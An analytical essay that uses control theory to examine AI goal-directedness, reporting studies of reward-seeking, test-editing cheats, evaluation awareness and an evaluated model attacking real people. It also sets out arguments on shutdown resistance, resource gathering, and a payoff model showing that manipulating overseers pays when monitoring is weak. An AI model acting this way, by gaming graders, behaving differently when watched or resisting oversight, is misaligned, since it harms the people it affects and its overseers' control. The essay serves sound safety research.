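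A tester can use the perturbation test without knowing the set point. Powers discusses experiments in which a person uses a control to keep a moving cursor beside a mark. The person could instead keep it a fixed distance from the mark, as a helmsman may hold a compass several degrees off course to allow for a known deviation. An experimenter who measured the distance from the mark would then record a constant error. The perturbation test measures how far disturbances move the cursor, so it would show that the person was regulating it well around a different set point.

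### Other explanations for a steady variable

A ball at the bottom of a bowl barely moves under a gentle, steady push. A tester who assumed the ball was on a flat table would predict that it would roll away, and so would mistakenly find almost perfect regulation. The tester cannot correct this mistake from the measurements alone, because the slope pushes back harder the further the ball moves, which is the same relationship as in a thermostat. But the ball has no sensor to cover, no heater to unplug and no energy supply of its own. If the tester includes the bowl in the prediction, the ball moves as far as predicted, and the test finds no regulation.

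Active compensation should also leave traces. If a disturbance that would otherwise shift the variable by 10 shifts it by only 0.5, something offset the other 9.5, and the tester can look for it in the heater's power use or the agent's log of actions. If a language model gives the same answer to a polite question and a rude one, there may be no compensation to find, because rudeness might never have affected the answer.

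Two variables that always move together pass or fail the test together. The temperature of a room and the temperature at the thermostat's sensor are normally almost equal, so to find out which one the thermostat holds steady, the tester has to change one without the other. Suppose a lamp warms the sensor by 5 degrees on a cold night without warming the room. With K = 9, the heater cuts back until the sensor is only 0.5 degrees warmer than before, which leaves the room 4.5 degrees colder. The thermostat has cancelled 90 per cent of the change at the sensor by changing the room's temperature, which nothing else was disturbing, so it holds the sensor's temperature steady. Powers claims more generally that control systems control what they sense. He calls the effects of their output that never return to their sensors "irrelevant side effects", although the thermostat's owner may care only about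 the side effect.

A system may also hold a variable steady against only some disturbances. A thermostat that controls only a heater cannot cool a room during a heatwave. If it turns the heater on only below 19 degrees, it does not respond to a fall from 20 to 19.5, so a tester who tried only small disturbances would wrongly conclude that it did not regulate the temperature. For an AI agent, the kind of disturbance may matter more than the size. An agent might restart a process after every crash, but not after an authorised operator stops it. Simulating fifty crashes would not show how the agent responds to an authorised stop, which is the case that worries the operators.

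### Separating the grader from the developers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding outputs that a grader, usually an automated process, scores highly. Developers try to build graders that reward what they want. When they succeed, a model that keeps its output in line with the developers' wishes behaves exactly like one that keeps it in line with what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) decouples what developers want from what the grader rewards, much as the lamp decouples the sensor from the room.

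Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described what different authorities preferred. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, a fictional EU law. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so a model could not copy the behaviour from them. The researchers did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

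Each measurement needs two copies of a model. One copy reads that the grader prefers a coding style f and that the developers prefer the alternative, and the other copy reads the reverse. Writing R for the share of outputs that use style f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, developers prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, developers prefer f).

The gap is positive when the grader's preference has more influence than the developers', and negative when it has less. Højmark and colleagues usually convert the rates to log-odds so that they can combine styles with very different starting rates. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the share that use a style to the share that do not.

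Documents about a single authority were a poor test of which authority a model followed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support EU law, and adopted the style. Putting the two authorities in conflict removes that reason for following EU law.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority in every case. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards graders. That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that a small gap in either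 direction is hard to interpret.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly on average, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to all documents. On two of the four evaluations that the researchers examined most closely, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

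Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
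|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These figures fit the perturbation test if the variable is the mismatch between the model's behaviour and what the grader rewards. If the grader switched from always rewarding a broken promise to always rewarding a kept one, and the model's behaviour did not change, the mismatch would shift by 100 percentage points. The late checkpoint's behaviour moved by 78 points, so the mismatch shifted by only 22. The checkpoint therefore cancelled 78 per cent of the shift, for an effective K of about 3.5. The early checkpoint cancelled 16 per cent, for an effective K of about 0.2. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap in a second test, in which it could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report.

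Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention the cheating methods, which suggests that training had taught the models something broader than specific ways to cheat.

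In these experiments, the model does not see its score before it acts. It responds to information about what will determine the score, so this is cause-controlled regulation. As Højmark and colleagues point out, the method also gives the same result for a model that seeks approval for its own sake and for one that seeks it to avoid modification. This is an advantage for a claim about regulation, which does not depend on the motive. However, the two models might behave very differently once grading stopped.

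### Is training a fair way to disturb a model?

Training a model on documents changes the model itself, unlike placing a lamp beside a thermostat. This is a problem because the conclusions are supposed to be about the model before training. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents alter only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the models' responses to a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after training.

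Both sets of documents in the promise experiment seem to have had a side effect, since the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after training on either set than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two trained copies removes any effect that the sets share, but not an effect that differs between them. For example, if the documents about the grader were more believable than those about the leadership, a model could seem to favour graders when it did not.

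That problem is less serious for comparisons over time, because every checkpoint received the same documents. The finding that o3 became more responsive to graders during training is therefore better supported than any claim about how responsive one checkpoint was. But it comes from a single training run, mostly on short and simple programming tasks.

Negative results are the weakest evidence. Models could often repeat the facts from the documents when asked, but failed to recall them during a more complicated task. A tester who found no gap would therefore not know whether the grader had no effect on the model's behaviour or the model had failed to recall the facts meant to act as the disturbance. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more capable models might detect an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise have behaved.

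### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure from behaviour how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure takes a proposed goal and constructs a series of models of how an agent with that goal would behave, from random to perfectly competent. It then finds the model that best predicts the system's actions. The score for a single decision is the average of

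ln p − ln(1/n),

where p is the probability that the best model gave to the action taken, and n is the number of available actions. A score of zero means that the goal predicts no better than chance.

In their example, a mouse stands between two places where a piece of cheese is equally likely to be. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is

0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

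A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, because the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well.

Moving the cheese serves the same purpose here as disturbing a variable. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse with a fixed habit of turning left would also score 0.69. Once the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, that habit scores zero. So the tester still has to create conditions in which the possible explanations predict different behaviour before the measure can distinguish them.

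The score and the perturbation test can lead to opposite conclusions, because the score ignores how much the actions achieve. Consider a thermostat that always switches a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but whose heater can warm the room by only 0.1 of a degree. The thermostat gets the highest possible score, since assuming that it wants a comfortable temperature would predict its actions perfectly, but it cancels only 1 per cent of a 10-degree loss. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero if the system has no influence on the outcome. Scheffler's dog, pawing at a door that will never open, would therefore score zero. It would get the highest possible score if pawing opened the door once in a million attempts and the dog always pawed.

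The amount cancelled usually matters more for a claim about danger, because it measures what happens to the variable people care about. The score could give an earlier warning, since it can detect consistent attempts that are still too weak to have much effect. The score is also useful when nobody has a precise candidate for the variable. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. They extend the score to search a whole class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

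A poor result on either measure may reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring how fully models use their relevant capabilities towards a given goal. A similar correction would help with the perturbation test. A thermostat with a weak heater may cancel the same small share of a disturbance as one with a faulty sensor, but a bigger heater would improve only the first.

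In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) disturbed the surroundings of an agent based on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When they blocked the way with a locked door and added a key, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that took it off the shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key.

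In grids without a door, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, so the goal square described what it was pursuing much better than the key did. But a tester who had seen only grids with doors would have had no reason to suspect that the key attracted the agent in its own right. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes and the key on one of them, the agent picked up the useless key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key.

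Arghal and colleagues conclude that testers need to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They cite earlier work showing that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and if the tester can design its environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. By their account, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures also work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified, or when several agents act at once. Some of these problems apply to regulation too, since an observer chooses the good set. But a tester who asks only whether one named variable stays within stated limits need not find the single correct goal.

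### When a system recognises the test

A thermostat responds to an open window in the same way whether or not a tester opened it, but a language model may respond differently to a tester. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses tests that the institute ran on models before their release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

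A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. Anthropic used a judge model to score transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, drawing on readings of Mythos's internal activity. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

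One can estimate the effect of a model's belief that it is being tested by treating that belief as another disturbance. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34 per cent to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a tester whose prompt revealed the test would have seen only about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the line. Even the 34 per cent may underestimate cheating in ordinary use, because the model could have suspected a test without being told.

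A model could therefore hold a variable steady against its operators in ordinary use but let it move when a disturbance looked like a test. This is another case of regulation against only some disturbances, but here which ones depends on what the model recognises as a test. Testers can make their disturbances harder to recognise, or study the outages and changes of instruction that happen anyway. They can also compare runs in which a model seems to suspect a test with runs in which it does not, but if it seems to suspect one in 96 per cent of runs, few remain for comparison.

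Bad behaviour during a test can be informative even when the model believes that nothing in the test is real. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model reasoned about simulations. By the same logic, an agent that works around a shutdown attempt in a test has shown that it can do so and sometimes does. If it lets the shutdown go ahead, the tester still has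 to estimate how likely it is that the agent recognised the test.

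## What dangerous behaviour follows from reliable regulation?

Warnings about AI usually concern untested situations, so they need an argument that predicts what a system will do from what it is like. The best-known such argument starts from goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Omohundro gave a shorter version in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If a machine's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay switched on, because it can't play while switched off. More resources, extra copies of itself and better algorithms would also help it play more or better chess, while a change of goal would make it play less.

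Shutdown avoidance and resource gathering take more than regulation. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Such a system has to predict what its actions would lead to and choose the best action. A thermostat does neither, but it still resists some corrections and can have harmful side effects.

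### Resistance to correction

Let y now stand for the room's temperature itself rather than its deviation, and let r be the set point. Let d be the temperature the room would reach without any help from people or the thermostat, and let m be the change people try to make, for instance with a fan heater or an open window. The thermostat adds K·(r − y), so

y = d + m + K·(r − y), and so y = (d + m + K·r)/(1 + K).

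With d = 10, r = 20 and K = 99, the room settles at 19.9 degrees. Someone who finds this too cool brings in a fan heater that would warm the room by 5 degrees on its own. The temperature rises by only 0.05 of a degree, because the thermostat cuts its own heating by 4.95 degrees. Turning the thermostat's dial up by 5 degrees instead warms the room by 4.95. So only 1 per cent of a correction to the variable takes effect, compared with 99 per cent of a change to the set point. The two shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a thermostat that resists fan heaters more strongly also follows its dial more closely.

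The danger therefore depends on whether people can change the regulator's target or only the quantity it regulates. For example, suppose a software agent keeps a warehouse's stock at a target level. A manager who can edit the target controls the stock almost perfectly, but if the manager can only send goods back, the agent reorders them, even though nothing in it is opposed to the manager.

People without access to the dial can still change the room's temperature. A wet cloth that makes the sensor read 5 degrees too low has the same effect as turning the dial up by 5, so anyone who can falsify a regulator's readings can steer it. A strong enough heat source can also overpower the thermostat, which can do no more than switch off its own heater. If the room would be 10 degrees without heating, a fan heater that adds 20 degrees would bring it to 30. The equation does not cover this case, because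 it assumes that the regulator never reaches the end of its range.

A learned system may have no dial for setting the value it holds steady. Watt's governor has none either, so changing the engine's speed means altering the machine. If training has fixed that value in an AI system, an instruction to hold a different one might work like a dial, or the system might counter the instruction as it would any other disturbance. Testers would have to try such an instruction to find out which happens.

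Omohundro's argument also implies that a system will defend its goal against change. A thermostat does nothing of the kind, because no part of it responds when someone turns the dial. Resistance to a new set point requires a further loop. Imagine a central controller in the building that holds the same room at 20 degrees by moving the thermostat's set point 9 degrees for every degree of error. The share of a change to the dial that takes effect is now

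K/(1 + K + 9K) = 99/991, or about 10 per cent.

Turning the dial up by 5 degrees warms the room by half a degree. We can predict this without attributing a goal to the controller, but we need evidence that the controller exists. Evidence that an AI system holds a variable steady is not evidence that it would also hold its set point steady.

### Side effects

The heat that the thermostat supplies is

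u = K·(r − y) = K·(r − d − m)/(1 + K).

With K = 99, the heating therefore offsets 99 per cent of a change in the weather, and the remaining 1 per cent affects the room temperature. The table assumes that each kilowatt raises the room temperature by 5 degrees and that the house shares a 5-kilowatt supply with a neighbour.

| Temperature without heating | Temperature with the thermostat | Power used, in kilowatts | Power left for the neighbour |
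|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.90 | 1.98 | 3.02 |
| 5 | 19.85 | 2.97 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 19.80 | 3.96 | 1.04 |
| −5 | 19.75 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

Keeping one room at a steady temperature makes the neighbour's supply depend on the weather, and almost nothing is left for the neighbour on the coldest night. When the effects add up, any regulator that holds y at r must contribute r − d − m, whether it responds to the error or to its cause, so the shortage is not specific to feedback. Insulation would help both households because it reduces the disturbance.

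Reliable regulation becomes dangerous when the supply it draws on is limited and someone else depends on that supply. Both conditions are common. An AI agent might keep a website's response time constant by taking more machines from a shared pool whenever visitors arrive. The website would look healthy while every other service on the pool slowed down. Omohundro warns that a machine pursuing almost any goal will gather resources without regard for whom it hurts. The thermostat's equation has no term for the neighbour, which explains the same disregard without attributing goals to the thermostat. To find such harm, observers have to monitor what a regulator draws on as well as what it holds steady.

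Consumption can also grow without any change in the weather. People who keep correcting a regulator act as a second regulator of the same variable. Suppose a room would settle at 19 degrees by itself. A heater with a set point of 20 and an air conditioner with a set point of 18 both act on it, each with a gain of 99. The temperature is then

y = (19 + 99·20 + 99·18)/(1 + 99 + 99) = 19,

exactly where it would have been with both machines off. But the heater is supplying 99 degrees of warmth and the air conditioner 99 degrees of cooling. Real machines would both be running at full power. A disagreement of 2 degrees is enough to use up everything the two sides have, provided that neither gives way and neither counts the cost.

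### Shutdown

An error-controlled thermostat does nothing to stop someone from switching it off. Before someone presses the switch, the temperature has not changed, so there is no error to correct. By the time the room cools, the thermostat is already off.

Error control can undo a shutdown if the regulator is separate from the thing that people shut down, as when a small program restarts a process that has stopped. An operator can still stop the small program first. But if two such programs check each other once a minute, and each restarts the other if it has stopped, the operator has to stop both between checks and may see each one reappear several times before managing it. Neither program predicts anything, and the only extra premise is that somebody, or some process of trial and error, arranged the pair this way.

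A single cause-controlled regulator could prevent its own shutdown, but this requires four things beyond regulation:

- It senses something that comes before a shutdown, such as a person walking towards the switch.
- Its predictions extend beyond the moment when it stops working, so the later fall in temperature counts as a deviation.
- Some action available to it, such as locking a door, affects whether the shutdown happens.
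- It selects its actions by their predicted effect on the temperature.

If the regulator counted deviations only while it was running, a shutdown would never count as a failure. Even with all four in place, the regulator might do something harmless, like heating the room in advance so that it stays warm longer after the shutdown.

In Omohundro's version, these requirements are part of having a goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that a chess robot gets very low utility from any future in which someone has unplugged it. To maximise expected utility, the robot will therefore prevent this, and if it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will stop the roboticist permanently.

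Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the argument to every way in which people can override an AI system. Let X be how fully the system would attain its goal if nobody ever intervened, v the probability that somebody does, and L the loss if they do. The expected attainment is

X − v·L.

Other things being equal, anything that makes people less likely to intervene raises this figure, and Clark argues that this is so for almost any goal that takes time. Clark does not conclude that the system will resist. It could simply comply, or it could make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove them. Each alternative to compliance has an expected gain of

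q·Δ − c − p·(L′ − v·L),

where q is the chance that it works, Δ the loss it would avoid, c its cost, p the chance that it provokes an intervention, and L′ the loss from that intervention. Say that v·L is 5, and that an attempt to influence the overseers costs 1, has an even chance of avoiding a loss of 4, and leads to a loss of 60 if it provokes an intervention. If the chance of provoking one is 10 per cent, the expected gain is 2 − 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, and the system does better by complying. If the chance is 1 per cent, the gain is 0.45, and the attempt pays. The system's goal is the same in both cases, and only the quality of the monitoring differs.

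Describing shutdown avoidance by prediction as regulation avoids the word "goal" but still assumes a system that is goal-directed in Clark's sense, meaning that its behaviour is well approximated by the maximisation of some objective. Clark's whole calculation still works if closeness to a set point replaces attainment of a goal. A thermostat that compared actions by their expected effect on future temperatures would then block its off switch under the same conditions, but it would also meet Clark's definition of goal-directed.

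Clark's argument has an important exception when a system predicts that its overseers will catch its mistakes. An intervention may then raise the system's expected attainment, which would give it a reason to preserve their power to intervene. The same applies to a predictive thermostat whose forecast includes a technician switching it off for ten minutes to repair a valve. Whether a system resists shutdown would then depend on what it predicts people will do afterwards.

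A benevolent goal might not solve the problem. Clark points out that a system whose goal is human welfare cannot achieve it by removing humanity, but may still promote it by manipulating the few people who can override the system. If the goal is the sum of billions of people's welfare, harm to a thousand manipulated overseers barely changes the total. Clark accepts that this argument fails if welfare includes everyone's control over how they are governed, or if the goal rules out violating autonomy however large the benefit. The argument also assumes that the system maximises the sum, which is a much stronger claim than that it keeps people's measured welfare steady.

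### Gathering resources

A regulator with fewer responses than the law of requisite variety requires will not necessarily acquire more. If the room would fall to −5 degrees without heating and the heater can supply only 15 degrees of warmth, the room settles at 10 degrees and the heater runs at full power all night, but nothing in the loop leads to a bigger heater being installed.

Planning could supply the missing step. A system will order a bigger heater if it can predict that the heater would keep the room closer to 20 degrees, can place the order, and chooses actions by such predictions. Learning can supply the same step without foresight. A machine like Ashby's homeostat steps through random settings until its essential variable returns to its limits. It would keep a setting that drew on the neighbour's electricity as readily as any other that worked.

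Selection can raise the average capacity of a group of systems without changing any individual system. Suppose a landlord installs heaters whose capacities are spread evenly between 5 and 25 degrees, and after a hard winter throws out every heater that supplied less than 20. The average capacity rises from 15 degrees to 22.5, although no heater has gained capacity. If training or a market works this way, the surviving AI systems could be ones that control large resources.

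How many resources a system gathers also depends on the added step. The homeostat stops searching when the variable is back within its limits. A planner facing a known range of disturbances gains nothing from more resources than the worst disturbance requires. Omohundro's condition, that more resources help the system play better chess, sets no such maximum, because a chess program can nearly always use more computing time.

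Philosophers have made a similar distinction about goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would further many of a person's goals but notes that the person would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because people also value fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise hold that whether extra resources and continued operation become useful to an AI system depends on the system and its constraints.

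Some mathematical results support the opposing view. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found earlier versions of Omohundro's argument compelling but mainly philosophical, so they built a model of it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Clark also cites a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Thorstad argues that such theorems do not establish the catastrophic claim. The 2021 theorem is about optimal policies, so it too assumes a system that chooses the best available action. A 2022 theorem by Turner and Tadepalli covers a wider class of decision-makers, those that can be redirected from one objective to another within a family of objectives. But Clark points out that it describes tendencies across many possible objectives, not facts about any particular system.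 Neither theorem therefore shows that a given regulator, with its actual set point, will gather resources.

### Effort without limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with a limited task, such as holding a variable steady, may do far more than the task requires. Suppose a superintelligent machine is told to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are accurate. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom as saying that the machine might "always assign a higher expected utility to continued action" than to stopping. It would go on building infrastructure to check its work. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for a reading group, gives Bostrom's name for this outcome, "infrastructure profusion".

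Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, makes the same point with an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. A 99.99 per cent chance scores higher than a 99.9 per cent chance, so the broom keeps pouring.

In both examples, the instruction sets a target for an object in the world, but the machine maximises the probability that it has met the target. A regulator of the number of paperclips would stop once it had counted the right number, and would make ten more if ten went missing. Bostrom's machine is better described as a regulator of its own confidence, with a set point of 100 per cent. It would stop if the set point were 99.9 per cent, but it never reaches 100 per cent, so it never stops.

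The argument also assumes that further effort carries no penalty. Suppose the machine has a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and each recount halves that chance. Successive recounts then reduce it by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 percentage points. The reductions never reach zero, so without a penalty the machine keeps recounting. But if each recount carries a penalty equal to 0.1 of a percentage point, the machine stops after three, because the fourth would gain less than the penalty.

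Marklund and colleagues explicitly assume a maximising agent in their theorem on catastrophe. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected value under a fixed measure of outcomes, which captures the designer's preferences only imperfectly. They show that under certain conditions this policy leads to catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes. On their account, the same imperfect measure can be harmless or disastrous depending on how hard and how competently the system optimises it.

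*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* argues that a deadline removes a machine's incentive to check its work endlessly. If the order is to deliver milk within ten minutes, nothing the machine does after that can affect whether it succeeded. An order to deliver it "as soon as possible" is riskier, since the machine could fetch the milk and then spend forever confirming that it had. The essay argues that a recurring target, such as exactly ten million paperclips every year, is also fairly safe, because seizing the planet's resources to recount this year's paperclips could provoke resistance and endanger next year's production.

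Recurring targets most resemble regulation, and the essay's defence of them is only partly convincing. They give the machine a reason to stop checking, but they also give a machine that plans ahead a reason to still be running next year, whereas the ten-minute task gives it no reason to keep running after ten minutes.

### Do satisficers become maximisers?

A satisficer is a system that settles for an option that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, defines it as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches some level. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips, for instance, is content when it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. Armstrong argues that such an agent has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. If U is utility and E is the expected value,

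E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not. For an agent that can rewrite itself, the change may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers to be about as dangerous as maximisers unless their programming rules out every version of this trick.

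A reader called BruceyB gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then offers 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is ½·8 + ½·9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

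Other readers replied that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the first offer. She has to rewrite herself only because she takes the first acceptable option at every step. The inequality also ranks options by expected utility, and a satisficer does not need the highest-ranked one. If an ordinary plan already meets the target, becoming a maximiser is one acceptable option among others. Armstrong still expects the agent to become one because this may be easier, but that assumes the agent looks for the easiest option, and so minimises effort.

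The remaining argument is still worrying, because an agent that accepts anything good enough has no reason to avoid a dangerous option that is good enough. It could also accept absurd options. As one commenter noted, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer could take that gamble and be satisfied, even though it would almost certainly get no paperclips. A regulator would detect that it had none and keep trying to produce them.

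The discussion also considered an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the target. According to one reply, it would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the target, because no bad news could then lower its expected utility. It would be regulating its estimate of utility rather than utility itself, much as a thermostat holds steady the temperature of its sensor rather than that of the room. A claim that an AI system is dangerous therefore depends heavily on whether the system holds steady a state of the world, its reading of that state, or its confidence in the reading.

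### Are homeostatic objectives safer?

Some researchers want to use regulation as a design for safer AI. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes that AI systems should have many objectives, each with a target, and that exceeding a target should count against the system as much as falling short. In a simple version, the system tries to minimise

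w₁·(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂·(x₂ − s₂)² + …,

where each x is an actual value, s its target and w its importance. If the weights are equal, reducing a deviation from 10 to 9 removes 19 units of penalty, while reducing one from 1 to 0 removes only 1 unit. The system therefore works on whatever is furthest from its target. Pihlakas expects it to rest when everything is near its target, to have little reason for extreme measures, and to accept new targets from people. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, offers gridworld benchmarks on these themes.

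The thermostat equation supports part of this. A regulator at its set point makes no effort beyond what the disturbances require, and it closely follows a change of set point. But Pihlakas adds a design assumption that the targets may change, and says that getting agents to accept new targets without resisting, escaping or reverting the changes is an unsolved problem. An agent that used its current targets to minimise the expected penalty over a long future could have the same reasons to resist as Omohundro's chess robot.

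Penalising squared deviations can encourage an agent to take precautions against rare events. Suppose an agent has produced the 100 paperclips it was asked for, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a thief will take them all. The expected penalty is 0.01·100² = 100, the same as for a guaranteed deviation of 10. The agent would therefore accept a sizeable deviation elsewhere to get rid of the thief.

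A commenter on Pihlakas's essay raises the problem of delegation. Suppose every thought and action carries a small penalty, making the agent too "lazy" to build a fortress around its paperclips. It could still rent a server and run a copy of itself without the penalty, and the copy would build the fortress with almost no effort from the original. Giving the agent other objectives would not help either, because it could attend to those while the copy works.

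Pihlakas replies that homeostasis is necessary for safety but was never meant to be sufficient. On this view, the original agent would be liable for any harm the copy did, and a well-designed copy would inherit the other objectives. Pihlakas also questions the task itself, because whoever ordered 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away, so the number in the bin need not stay at 100. These replies describe a well-designed agent but do not show that an agent with a squared penalty would behave like one. Liability, for instance, would deter such an agent only if the penalty included the consequences. Soares's slides suggest a stricter requirement. They define a "Task" as a goal bounded in space, time and effort, and apply the same limits to the system's internal optimisation routines, so that nothing in the system is open-ended.

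A regulator keeps working for as long as it misses its target, even if the target is unreachable. A thermostat with an unreachable set point runs its heater at full power indefinitely, and an integrator keeps raising its demand for as long as the error lasts. Pihlakas acknowledges a similar risk in homeostatic agents. An agent can end up attending only to an objective it cannot achieve, because that objective stays furthest from its target, so designers need a rule for when the agent should give up. If such an agent could also acquire resources, an impossible target would be more dangerous than a modest one, even though neither target requires maximising anything.

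### What goals still predict better

Some dangerous acts happen only once. An AI agent that copies confidential files to an outside server and then returns to its normal work has not held any variable steady. If people had blocked its first route and it had found another, they could describe the episode as regulation of its progress, but without obstacles there is no regulation to describe. Clark notes that a system can achieve some goals without continuing to operate, by starting an irreversible process and leaving it to run. Such a goal does not imply that the system will avoid shutdown, and shutting it down afterwards would not stop the process. A forecaster who knew what the agent was trying to do would at least know which act to guard against.

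Attributing goals to a system is also a better way to predict new methods. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro considers a system that finds it useful to rewrite itself, although its designers have put barriers around its code. It might build other programs to do the forbidden computations, or write an interpreter on top of its own code and modify that instead. A record of the disturbances the system has countered would contain neither method, but someone who assumes that the system will use whatever serves its goal can predict that it will look for a way around the barriers.

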